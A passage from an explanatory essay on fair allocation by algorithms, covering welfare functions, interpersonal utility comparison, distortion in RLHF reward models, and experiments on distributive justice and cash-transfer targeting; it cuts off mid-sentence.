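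Suppose A and B both report an α of 0.2 and a β of 0.1. As long as A is ahead, every unit of the gap between them takes away 0.1 on A's account and 0.2 on B's, so the designer maximises

0.7 × A's utility + 1.3 × B's utility.

The best division gives A about 5.4 hours and B about 4.6, instead of 8 and 2. Ordinary total utility falls from 14.14 to 13.57, which Shirali and colleagues call the loss. The new total, which includes the dislike of inequality, rises from 11.60 to 12.08, which is the gain.

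They prove general limits on the loss for goods that can be divided, where each person's utility is proportional to the amount received. With the same α and β, an item moves from A to B only if B values it at least 0.7/1.3, or 54%, as much as A does, so the move loses at most 46% of the item's value to A. The limit on the overall loss is also 46%, including in a very large population where everyone reports these values. By contrast, Shirali and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a strict requirement that nobody prefer someone else's share can lose nearly all of the total utility as the population grows. When people value things almost equally, the gain can be many times the loss, since sharing them then reduces total utility very little.

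One person can still lose a great deal. Suppose 100 people have almost the same tastes, but one of them values every good slightly more. Maximizing the ordinary sum of utilities gives that person everything. Adding even a mild penalty for inequality can lead to nearly equal shares, which leaves that person with about a hundredth of their former utility. Shirali and colleagues suggest that such a loss may be due to the original division, which seems right in this case.

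The method disadvantages users with low expectations. If B is resigned to having less than A and reports an α close to zero, B's share falls from 4.6 hours to about 2.7. Users who report a stronger objection to being behind get more, so they also have a reason to exaggerate. Shirali and colleagues discuss payments that would make honesty the best strategy, but these would raise the same problem for poor users as the accuracy auctions. Their results are entirely theoretical, and they have not yet shown that users can put sensible numbers on α and β.

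### When communities disagree

Both methods end by adding up what people report, and Bondi and colleagues are wary of this. They imagine a majority voting for a polluting factory beside a river, against the objections of the people who live at the site. In their view, nobody's basic capabilities should be a means to other people's welfare, so the residents' objections should count for more than their votes alone.

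They recommend discussion aimed at finding decisions that everyone can reasonably accept. One example is vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation programme that uses software to look for points of agreement. Such discussion could work well where people misunderstand each other, as the staff and volunteers did at 412 Food Rescue. It is less promising where people understand each other but want different things. Bondi and colleagues give the example of designers who want to stop poaching and a community that finds elephant hunting acceptable. They accept that such a project may have to end.

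Ending a project isn't neutral, though. If two neighbourhoods can't agree on how to divide home help and the city drops the new system, the old division continues, which favours the neighbourhood that was already getting more. If the city goes ahead anyway, it has to decide how much of one neighbourhood's capability to trade for another's. This raises the same problem of interpersonal comparison as summing utilities. Protecting a minimum for everyone would rule out the worst trades, but the city would still need a rule for trades above that minimum.

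### Demands for evidence

Some critics doubt that better objectives can fix the field. In *AI for Good*, an interview published before the 2026 AI summit in India, Birhane (2026) argues that solving hunger and unequal access to education requires political will and negotiation, which technology can't supply. She compares building AI for good on biased data, without addressing the politics, to "building a palace with rotting wood". She also accuses large technology companies of using good causes to improve their image while contributing to war and environmental damage. She would drop the "AI for good" label and support small community projects that don't use it.

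Birhane is right that these problems are political, but an algorithm can still divide a charity's food better or worse while the politics continues. More usefully, she demands that governments ask for sound evidence of benefits before they adopt a system. Community projects should have to meet the same demand, and she gives no measurements for the ones she praises. For 412 Food Rescue, a simulation of donations and distances is a start, but the most important evidence would come from the people who eat the food and show whether they could count on more and better meals.

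## Whether utilities inferred from limited data can be added

Suppose the charity does ask the people who eat the food, and each of them honestly rates their life out of 10. We still can't tell from the ratings whether a point means the same amount of benefit in every life. Every remedy depends on some comparison of this kind. Gains have to be comparable before we can add them, we have to identify the worst off before we can favour them, and a city that trades one person's outings for another's meals has to weigh the two. If no such comparison is possible, equal shares look more attractive because they don't require one.

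The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that comparisons of satisfaction between people have no scientific basis. An observer can find out whether A prefers five hours of help to a new bed by offering A the choice. But no choice that A and B make between their own options shows that A's satisfaction is greater than B's. Robbins accepted that people compare satisfactions every day, but he thought these comparisons rested on value judgements, which observation couldn't confirm.

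*Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) describes two economics professors, one of whom uses a wheelchair, who both want the only reserved parking space by their building. They readily agree that the wheelchair user should have it, then teach a class that comparing people's utilities has no scientific basis. The story shows how awkward this position is in practice. It suggests that some comparisons are easy, but agreeing on who needs a parking space more does not provide numbers that can be added.

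### What each kind of comparison permits

Robbins treated comparability as all or nothing. Sen and other economists later asked which comparisons each welfare function requires. Their test is to change the utility numbers in ways that preserve everything we know and see whether the function still ranks outcomes in the same order. If we know only how B ranks three outcomes, utilities of 1, 2 and 3 contain the same information as 1, 20 and 21. A welfare function that ranks outcomes differently under the two lists depends on information we don't have.

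*Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) surveys the results, and *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) applies them to automated policy-making. The table assumes that a rule treats everyone alike, ranks an outcome higher if it is better for everybody, and compares two outcomes without regard to any third. The last row isn't in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's list, but it matters for the home-help service.

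| What we can compare between people | Changes that lose no information | Rules we can use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; we know only each person's ranking | Any increasing formula, different for each person | None |
| Levels (who is better off) | Any increasing formula, the same for everyone | Maximin |
| Gains and losses | One multiplier for everyone, and a separate added constant for each person | The sum |
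| Levels, gains and losses | One multiplier and one added constant for everyone | The sum, maximin, the Gini-based rule |
| All of these, and ratios, measured from a true zero | One multiplier for everyone | All of the above, and every degree of inequality aversion |
| Only ratios within each person's life, from a true zero | A separate multiplier for each person | Nash welfare |

The first row comes from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Suppose a rule has to turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one social ranking. If everyone prefers X to Y, the rule must put X above Y, and its ranking of X and Y must depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that any rule that meets these conditions makes one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. If three users rank three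 plans X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, then two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

Measuring each person's utility more precisely does not help if the measurements can't be compared between people. The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem, for example, come from each person's own preferences among gambles, so the service stays in the first row until someone supplies the weights for adding them.

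If we can compare gains but not levels, the sum is the only rule left. Suppose two people face two outcomes with the same total, one with utilities of 5 and 1 and the other with 4 and 2. Since we can't compare levels, we can subtract 4 from the first person's utility and 1 from the second's in both outcomes without changing the ranking. That leaves 1 and 0 in the first outcome and 0 and 1 in the second, and a rule that treats people alike must rank these equally. The same steps work for any two outcomes with the same total.

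Blackorby and colleagues consider these modest information requirements an important advantage of utilitarianism over rules that transform utilities before adding them. It is an advantage only for someone who can compare gains in utility, which, as Sen noted, are harder to observe than levels of utility. A caseworker who is sure that B is worse off than A, but has no idea which of them would gain more from a sixth hour, can apply maximin but cannot tell which choice gives the larger sum.

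### Changing B's units

Suppose the home-help service records A's and B's benefits on forms with a maximum of 20 points, then gives B a new form with a maximum of 40. B's recorded utility rises from 2 to 4 times the square root of B's hours. Nothing about B has changed, but the division with the largest sum moves from 8 hours for A and 2 for B to 5 hours each. If the service doubles B's scale again, B gets 8 hours.

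| B's recorded utility | Largest sum | Nash welfare | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × √hours | 8 and 2 | 5 and 5 | 2 and 8 |
| 4 × √hours | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| 8 × √hours | 2 and 8 | 5 and 5 | 8 and 2 |

Maximin moves in the opposite direction because B looks better off on the larger scale. Nash welfare stays at 5 and 5 whatever the two multipliers are.

Other changes affect the rules differently. If the service adds 3 to B's original utility, the sum is still largest when A gets 8 hours and B gets 2. But Nash welfare now gives A about 6.4 hours and B 3.6, and maximin gives them about 3.9 and 6.1. If the service instead squares both users' original utilities, which doesn't change who is better off, maximin and Nash welfare keep their original divisions, while maximizing the sum gives A all 10 hours. So a designer who trusts the zero on each form but not the size of a point has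 a reason to use Nash welfare even without disliking inequality. But if B really does gain twice as much from each hour, Nash welfare ignores that too.

### Common scales and what they assume

The usual fix is to rescale each person's utility so that their best outcome has a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0. In the example, A's utility from all 10 hours is 12.65 and B's is 6.32. Dividing by these figures gives both users the same function, the square root of a tenth of their hours, so maximizing the sum divides the hours equally. Rescaling stops the units of the forms from affecting the result, but it also discards the difference between the users if A really does gain twice as much as B.

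This scaling assumes that the gap between the best and worst outcomes matters equally for everyone. Someone who uses home help to avoid a little dusting then counts as much as someone who can't get out of bed without it. The scaling can be defended as "one person, one vote", but that is a principle of fairness, not a measurement.

Scaling each user's utilities from 0 to 1 also makes the result depend on which options are listed. Suppose plan X is really worth 6 to A and 2 to B, and plan Y is worth 4 to A and 3 to B, so X has the higher total. With only these two plans, each gets a scaled total of 1 and they tie. Now add plan Z, worth 0 to A and 2 to B. Z replaces Y as A's worst option, so A's scaled utility for Y rises from 0 to 0.67, while B's utilities for X and Y stay at 0 and 1. Y now wins by 1.67 to 1, although neither user ranks Z first and X and Y are worth the same to each user as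 before.

Another common scale makes each person's utilities add up to 1 across the options. If a person likes several options, each gets a lower score, and the scores also depend on which options are listed.

Argenziano and Gilboa instead look for a unit in people's behaviour. Like Ng, they count the smallest change a person notices as one unit for everybody. They use psychologists' definition of noticing, which is detecting a change with a given reliability, typically 75% of the time. They prove that, under a weak condition, society must then maximise a weighted sum of utilities, dividing each person's utility by the size of the smallest change they notice. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed the same weights in 1881.

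This partly answers Robbins, because an experimenter can measure the steps. But the claim that a barely noticeable improvement matters equally in every life is still a value judgement. It also means that someone whose illness dulls their perception counts for less. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest that policy could use weights based on health and age instead of measuring everybody. These weights would be enough to settle the parking dispute. They also show that a competitive market maximises a weighted sum, but with weights that follow "one dollar one vote".

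### Distortion

A rule that uses only people's rankings or choices doesn't account for how strongly they feel, so it can miss the option with the highest total utility. Computer scientists measure how far a rule can fall short by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable total utility to the total the rule achieves. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always achieves the highest total, and a distortion of 3 means that it may achieve only a third of it.

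In a hypothetical vote, 100 tenants choose whether their landlord should repair the lift or keep the office open later. Later hours win by 51 votes to 49, although the 51 barely care which they get and the 49 can't leave their flats without the lift. If each tenant's utilities for the two options add up to 1, the 51 might value both at about 0.5, and the 49 might value the lift at 1 and later hours at 0. The lift then has a total utility of about 74.5 and later hours about 25.5, so the winning option provides roughly a third of the best total.

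From the votes alone, the landlord can't tell this case from one in which the 51 care a great deal and the 49 hardly at all. Tossing a coin would give an expected total of 50 in either case, and the better option could never be worth more than 75.5. The coin's worst-case ratio is therefore only 1.51, compared with 2.92 for following the vote.

These figures assume that each tenant's utilities add up to 1. If the 51 tenants value later hours at 0.001 and the lift at 0, the ratio is about 961, and smaller values increase it without limit. The classic limits on distortion therefore assume that utilities are already normalised. Even with normalised utilities, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) reports that with m options, the distortion of any rule that picks a single winner grows at least in proportion to m², and that of any lottery at least in proportion to √m.

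### One reward model for many people

Many language models learn from choices like the tenants' votes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. If r(x) and r(y) are the scores of two answers, the usual formula for the chance that people prefer x is

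1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, without letting it move too far from its original behaviour. The formula behind the scores, called the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a single score regardless of who is choosing. If people disagree, the reward model treats their disagreement as random noise around a single opinion.

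Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context". In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most customers don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need the grant.

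Suppose 80% of students gain 1 unit of benefit from essay advice and nothing from information about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units from the grant information and nothing from the advice. The average benefit is 2 for the grant information and 0.8 for the advice. If everyone picks what is better for them, the advice wins 80% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The model would learn the same scores if the grant information were worth only 0.5 to the students who need it.

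Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two answers, the scores rank answers by their Borda count, here the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. This is in effect the rule used to combine the rankings at 412 Food Rescue. The scores follow this order because training adjusts them until each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. A higher score raises an answer's predicted win rate against every other answer, so answers with higher actual win rates must end up with higher scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournaments.

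The Borda rule tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. That may be a good way to settle a disagreement about tone. But win rates give little information about the size of a benefit, and they depend on which other answers are in the comparison. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding several near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the rest, much as plan Z changed the scaled totals.

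The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. Real reward models use shared parameters to score answers that were not in their training data. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one answer below another even if everyone prefers the first.

### How much total utility the comparisons can lose

People don't always choose consistently, which turns out to help. Gölz and colleagues assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and prefers x to y with probability

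1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where u is that user's own utility and β measures how reliably choices follow utility. Someone who feels strongly will then pick the same answer almost every time, while someone who hardly cares will pick almost at random. The comparisons therefore contain some information about intensity. But the curve flattens out, so a very strong preference looks much like a fairly strong one.

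They prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers, however many users take part. A single reward model does worse in general. If nothing restricts the language model's choice of answer, they prove that its distortion is at most D², and for large β it is at least about β, twice the minimum.

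| β | How often a user picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee (D) | Upper limit for one reward model (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable users make the guarantee worse, because they choose so consistently that their choices no longer show how much they care.

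An example with β = 5 shows where the loss comes from. About 20% of users value one particular answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The first group picks the special answer 99% of the time and the second picks it 38% of the time, so it wins about half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.2, two and a half times that of the rest, but nothing in the comparisons distinguishes it.

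Requiring the trained model to stay close to the original can make a single reward model far worse. Suppose 97.5% of users value answer P at 0.2, Q at 0 and R at 1, while 2.5% value only Q, at 1. The original model almost never produces R, so training can mostly only choose between P and Q. But the raters compared nearly everything with R. With β = 5, Q beats R in 3.1% of comparisons and P beats R in 3.0%, so the reward model scores Q higher than P. Training then moves the language model towards Q, even though P's average utility is nearly eight times as high. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion in such cases can grow exponentially with β, and that it has no limit under some ways of choosing which pairs to compare.

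An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, does not use scores. Its name refers to Nash equilibrium, not Nash welfare. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the example it would favour P, which beats Q in about 71% of direct comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds D, with or without the requirement to stay close to the original model, so no method can have a better general guarantee from one comparison per user.

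All these alignment bounds assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale and that β is the same for everyone. The Borda theorem needs neither assumption, but it covers only what the reward model does, not how much benefit is lost. Only the product of β and utility affects anyone's choices, so if B's utilities doubled and B's β halved, B would choose as before. With a common β, the utility gap at which people choose correctly 75% of the time is log 3 divided by β for every user. This gap acts as a shared unit of utility, like Edgeworth's. A tired or confused rater who chooses erratically is therefore treated as someone who hardly cares, even if a great deal depends on the answer.

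Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain structural assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one reveals which types of user exist and how common they are. That is enough to maximise any social welfare function, including those that take inequality into account. One comparison per person can't distinguish a population in which nobody cares from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. How long people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

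### Keeping groups apart

Other researchers stop merging users into one reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method estimates a range of possible scores for each answer, and developers can take a wide range as a warning that hidden context may matter. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that sort raters into clusters and train a reward model for each. They also describe a method that, without sorting raters, fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the share of people who prefer each answer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines how the loss from ordinary training arises for each participant and group, which a single distortion figure doesn't show.

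When each group has its own reward model, MaxMin-RLHF proposes using maximin, which maximizes the score of the worst-off group. This requires comparing utility levels across groups, which can't be inferred from people's choices between answers. Adding 100 to every score in one group's reward model doesn't change its predictions about which answers the group prefers, but it makes the group look much better off. The developer therefore has to choose a zero point for each group's scores before identifying the worst-off group.

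*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) avoids comparing the groups. Its method, GLHF, varies the mix of answers a user gets according to the groups they belong to. If half the users value only one answer and half value only another, any fixed mix achieves half the possible total, but a system that can tell the two types apart achieves all of it. However, groups overlap. A user may be disabled, elderly and a recent migrant, and a separate model for every combination would leave very little data for each. GLHF instead learns one policy for all the combinations, and its distortion is at most D within every listed group once it has enough data from that group. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the system is free to give it, the distortion approaches 1.

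Brodkey and colleagues tested this on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained each method on one simulated comparison per person and measured the benefit with ratings held back from training. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning, so it got roughly 93% of its best total instead of 78%. GLHF had lower distortion in every group they evaluated. These results may not carry over from coffee to college aid, and they depend on treating a point on one person's rating scale as equal to a point on another's. The developer also has to name the groups in advance, so a system that doesn't record income can't protect low-income students as a group.

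Still, measuring each group against its own best outcome removes the need to compare one group's benefit with another's. A chatbot can do this because telling one student about the Pell Grant takes nothing from anyone else. The home-help service has only 10 hours. With separate reward models for A and B, the service would know more about what each prefers, but it would still have to decide whose hour to cut.

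### Learning a welfare function from past decisions

A service might hope to avoid choosing a welfare function by learning one from decisions that people already trust. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study this for rules of the form

W = (w₁u₁^p + w₂u₂^p + … + wₙuₙ^p)^(1/p),

where the w's are weights on people and p is 1 minus the degree of inequality aversion, g. The program sees pairs of options, the utilities that each option gives everyone, and which one the decision maker chose. If the weights are known, the number of decisions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. If it has to learn the weights too, the number grows slightly faster than the population, and Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that the computation could be prohibitively expensive for a whole country.

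The researchers tested the method with utility functions that Lee and colleagues had learned from 18 people involved in the charity 412 Food Rescue. They simulated decisions using a value of p and weights they had chosen, and the program's estimates came closer to those weights as it got more data with less noise. This shows that the method can recover a rule when one exists, but not that the charity's staff followed one.

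The method also treats the utilities as known, so its results depend on the units used to measure them. Suppose the home-help service has always chosen equal hours over 8 for A and 2 for B. With the original utilities and equal weights for both users, that choice implies an inequality aversion above about 0.36. If B's form has twice as many points, equal hours give the larger sum, 17.89 against 16.97, and the same choice is consistent with no inequality aversion. Letting the program learn the weights doesn't help, because it can't distinguish a service that gives B's benefit extra weight from one that records it in larger units.

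## Whether help should go to the worst off or to those who gain most

Even if the home-help service knew A's and B's utilities exactly, on a scale that everyone trusted, it would still have to choose how to divide the hours. Giving 8 hours to A and 2 to B would produce the largest total utility, while giving 2 to A and 8 to B would make their utilities equal.

The choice is easy when the worst-off person also gains most from help. When these are different people, every way of dividing help gives something up. Manski (2025) makes a similar point about medicine in *What is the general Welfare?* If a treatment works better for some groups than for others, doctors can't equalise both the rate of treatment and the results. Suppose it cures 80% of treated patients in one group and 40% in another. Treating half of each group cures 40% of the first and 20% of the second. To cure the same share of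 both, doctors would have to treat twice as large a share of the second group. A service therefore often can't keep a promise of both equal treatment and equal outcomes.

Manski wants economists to build welfare functions from people's actual preferences, including those about equity, instead of assuming that everyone cares only about their own share. Researchers have some evidence about those preferences, and it doesn't fit any of the usual formulas very well.

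### The same numbers as needs and as tastes

*On Dividing Justly* (Yaari and Bar-Hillel, 1984) asked people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two men, Jones and Smith. Jones absorbs 100 milligrams of "vitamin F" from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith absorbs 50 milligrams from each grapefruit and each avocado. Both men care only about getting as much of the vitamin as possible, and they can't trade afterwards.

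Smith should get the avocados, since they are useless to Jones, which leaves the question of how to divide the 12 grapefruit. Giving them all to Jones produces the largest total, with 1,200 milligrams for Jones and 600 for Smith. Giving Jones 8 and Smith 4 leaves each with 800 milligrams.

Other respondents were given the same numbers, presented as tastes. Jones loves grapefruit and would pay up to $1.00 a pound for them, but he detests avocados. Smith likes both fruits equally and would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either. The men are in the same income-tax bracket. In further versions, Yaari and Bar-Hillel reduced Smith's number from 50 to 20, and in the version about needs they also reduced it to 9.1. The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each division.

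| Version | Respondents | Half of each fruit to each man | Equal benefit | Largest total | Other divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs, Smith at 50 | 163 | 8 | 82 | 2 | 8 |
| Needs, Smith at 20 | 146 | 4 | 82 | 3 | 11 |
| Needs, Smith at 9.1 | 52 | 17 | 38 | 12 | 33 |
| Tastes, Smith at 50 | 122 | 9 | 28 | 35 | 28 |
| Tastes, Smith at 20 | 102 | 12 | 6 | 47 | 35 |

When Smith's body was worse at absorbing the vitamin, getting only 20 milligrams from each fruit, 82% of people gave him enough extra grapefruit for both men to get 400 milligrams, even though another split would have raised their total from 800 to 1,440. When Smith merely cared less about fruit, only 6% compensated him. *Judgments of Distributive Justice* (Bar-Hillel, 1992) reports the same reversal. People give more of a good to whoever benefits less from it if it meets a need, but to whoever benefits more if it gives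 pleasure.

Even for needs, people would give up only so much total benefit for equality. When Smith gets 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, equal benefit raises his intake from 109 milligrams to 200 but cuts Jones's from 1,200 to 200. Equal benefit was still the most popular answer, but 62% chose something else.

A utilitarian could explain the equal split of milligrams by saying that people expected extra vitamins to do less and less good, but the returns would have to diminish very steeply for that split to maximise total health. Even if health rose only with the logarithm of the vitamin dose, total health in the first version would be highest if Jones got all 12 grapefruit, a division that 2% chose. For the same reason, that division has the highest Nash welfare. A minimum dose that Smith needed to stay well would explain the answers better, though the question didn't mention one.

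The comparison with tastes is harder to interpret because the price someone would pay isn't a measure of welfare, so respondents may not have accepted that the two versions described equal benefits. Yaari and Bar-Hillel also tried another problem about needs. Jones still needed vitamin F, which only grapefruit contained, but he now needed half a milligram of vitamin G, which only avocados contained, to process each milligram of F. Smith needed only vitamin G. The possible pairs of benefits were the same as in the first version, including 800 each and 1,200 with 600. This time only 37% of 110 people chose equal benefit, and 38% chose the largest total. The division with the largest total also splits the avocados evenly and gives Jones the grapefruit that Smith can't use, so it may have looked fair for reasons unrelated to the total.

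In another version, nobody knew how much vitamin the fruits contained, and the two men held different beliefs about it. About a third of 145 respondents gave each man half of each fruit, but 51% equalised the vitamins each man believed he was getting, even though the two beliefs couldn't both be true. A designer who asks users how much they would benefit could make the same mistake by treating users' equal estimates as equal benefits.

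Most of the respondents were young Israelis applying to the Hebrew University between 1978 and 1980. At the end of the entrance exam, each had five minutes to answer one of the questions, so some may have looked for a correct solution instead of consulting their sense of justice. But lecture audiences gave similar answers, and two groups of economists and economics students, one in Israel and one in the United States, answered the first question almost identically.

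The experiments suggest that the home-help service needs more information than the multipliers of 4 and 2. B's multiplier might be low because lifting takes up half of each visit, or because B doesn't much mind a dusty kitchen. Many people would give B extra hours in the first case but not the second, while a program that receives only the multipliers has to treat both cases alike.

### Compromises between groups

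Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the sum directly with Nash welfare. They asked American adults to imagine that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives. One scenario offered these savings, in dollars per medical visit:

| | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
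|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal one | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal two has the highest sum and proposal three has the highest product. In scenarios like this, where the two rules led to different choices, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. When people also saw charts of the numbers, 67% to 76% of answers matched the product.

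Proposal three also does the most for the worst-off group and gives everyone the same, so a preference for it could have several explanations. Moore and colleagues therefore looked at cases where the product ranked proposals differently from maximin, and cases where it ranked them differently from a sum that subtracts a penalty for gaps between groups. People preferred the proposal with the higher product in both kinds of case, whatever the size of the penalty.

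This is compatible with utilitarianism, because the numbers measure dollars and years rather than utility. As Moore and colleagues note, the product ranks options in the same order as a sum of logarithms, so someone who thinks each extra dollar does less good could choose proposal three to maximise total benefit. The researchers also asked for the "best compromise", which may have encouraged people to look for an option every group could accept.

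Other experiments put people behind a veil of ignorance, where Rawls would expect them to protect the worst position. But Moore and colleagues cite work by Bruner in which participants preferred maximising the total to maximising the lowest share, and they report a similar result from Frohlich and colleagues. These choices reflect people's attitudes to their own risks as well as their views about fairness, since someone may be happy to gamble with their own share but think it wrong to gamble with B's.

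These results are hard to fit with one formula. People chose the product over the sum in the health scenarios, but almost nobody chose the division with the highest product when Jones and Smith needed vitamins. Yaari and Bar-Hillel concluded that a satisfactory theory of distributive justice would need "considerable detail and finesse", which suggests that it would be hard to write as an objective function.

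### Language models as judges

Moore and colleagues also gave the health scenarios to language models, with written descriptions of the calculations in place of the charts. GPT-4's choices favored the product over the sum more strongly than people's did. But in the scenarios that used only the values 1, 51 and 101, it often failed to choose the proposal that was best under both rules. It picked that proposal more often than chance only when the prompt explained how to calculate the product. On scenarios with more varied numbers, it did better than chance in every condition. Claude 3 behaved similarly, and smaller models did worse.

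So a model can match people's preference in the contested cases and still depart from it in the easy ones. GPT-4 and Claude 3 are several generations old, and newer models probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes. But better arithmetic wouldn't show which rule a model follows, or whether it would distinguish B's disability from B's indifference to dust. Anyone who wants to use a model to divide resources should test it both on cases where all the rules agree and on cases where they don't.

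How often the rules disagree depends on the problem. They disagreed in 17% of Moore and colleagues' randomly generated scenarios, but in only about 0.7% of cases (89 of 12,600) from the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas for self-driving cars. A designer can check how often the rules disagree on the problem at hand before spending months choosing between them.

### Whether majorities can settle a moral question

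Yaari and Bar-Hillel count judgements like these as evidence about justice. They follow Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people compare what their proposed principles recommend with their considered judgements, and revise one or the other until they fit. If a rule recommends a division that 2% of people choose when 82% choose another, its supporters need to explain why.

A utilitarian can fairly reply that large majorities have held terrible moral views, and that five minutes at the end of an exam allows little reflection. But Harsanyi's theorem also rests on premises that people accept because they seem plausible, and a utilitarian who gives no weight to intuitions would struggle to defend those premises. The disagreement is about whether to trust intuitions about general principles more than intuitions about particular cases.

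In the experiments, most respondents didn't choose the largest total when they divided help between people with different needs, so a team that maximises the sum can't present that choice as a neutral technical default. But majority support for helping B doesn't strengthen B's claim, since Smith would have needed the vitamins just as much if 82% had voted to give Jones all the grapefruit.

### Cash for the poorest or for those who gain most

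Many aid programs avoid the question by looking only at poverty. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) describes a common method, the proxy means test. Staff collect a short survey about each household, a model estimates how poor it is, and the program pays the poorest households until it reaches capacity. The paper's Ethiopian case study measures welfare by the number of people below the poverty line whom the program correctly identifies, regardless of how much each would gain.

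*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) also doesn't account for differences in how much households gain from a transfer. It assumes that households consume the whole transfer and that their other income stays the same, although it cites reviews finding that transfers tend to increase work and earnings. If some households can invest the money and others can't, the same transfer may do very different amounts of good.

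Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, measured how much this matters in rural Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, gave about $1,000, three quarters of an average household's yearly spending, to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. The researchers studied 4,749 eligible households, both in villages that got the money and in villages that didn't. A machine-learning program used 16 characteristics, such as household size and employment, to predict how much each household would consume per person without the transfer and how much the transfer would raise the household's total consumption.

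The researchers then compared the poorer half of the households with the half that would gain most. Only 26% of the poorer half were also in the half that gained most, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In a working paper of the same title, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) reported that consumption per person was 45% lower in the poorer half than in the half that gained most. But the transfer raised household consumption by 64% more in the half that gained most.

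Household size explains much of this conflict. Households in the poorer half averaged about three people, and those in the half that gained most averaged about six. The same transfer raised household consumption by about $247 in the poorer half and $405 in the other, adjusted for local prices, but the gain per person was larger in the poorer half, at roughly $83 compared with $67. Choosing recipients to maximize the total gain would also pass over many widows, who made up 36% of the poorer half and 12% of the half that gained most.

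Haushofer and colleagues next asked which households a planner would choose if there were enough money for half of them. The table applies the same family of welfare functions as before, with inequality aversion g, this time to consumption per person.

| Inequality aversion | Share of the poorer half chosen | Share of the half that gains most chosen |
|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | 26% | 100% |
| g = 0.5 | 36% | 87% |
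| g = 1 | 43% | 78% |
| g = 2 | 53% | 68% |
| g = 4 | 64% | 59% |

Even at g = 1, the planner picks fewer of the poorer households than a lottery would, so concern for the poor doesn't automatically favour a proxy means test. The planner picks more of the poorer half than of the half that gains most only once g reaches a value somewhere between 2 and 4.

The result also depends on the shape of the utility curve. With another common type of curve, the planner chose 91% of the poorer half and 35% of the half that gained most at a setting where a coin toss for $100 is worth the same as a certain $41. At that setting, an extra dollar counts about 43 times as much for someone whose consumption is $500 lower. The 2022 working paper had reported that the planner chose at least as many households from the half that gained most as from the poorer half throughout the range it tested, which included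 this setting. The published version concludes that targeting only the poorest is unattractive unless the planner is "extremely redistributive".

The result also depends on which outcome is measured and how gains are predicted. For income, the overlap between the two halves was 45%, close to chance. On an index of food security, the working paper found some evidence that poorer households gained more, though Haushofer and colleagues attribute this to the index measuring food per person. Simpler prediction methods picked households that gained much less than predicted, so a designer who relied on them could easily underestimate the conflict. The conflict may not arise everywhere. The working paper cites a study of cash transfers in Niger that found no evidence of a trade-off.

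### The weights behind a Mexican program

A program that ranks one group above another may value that group more, or may simply expect it to gain more. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a way to separate the two. They write the value of enrolling a household as

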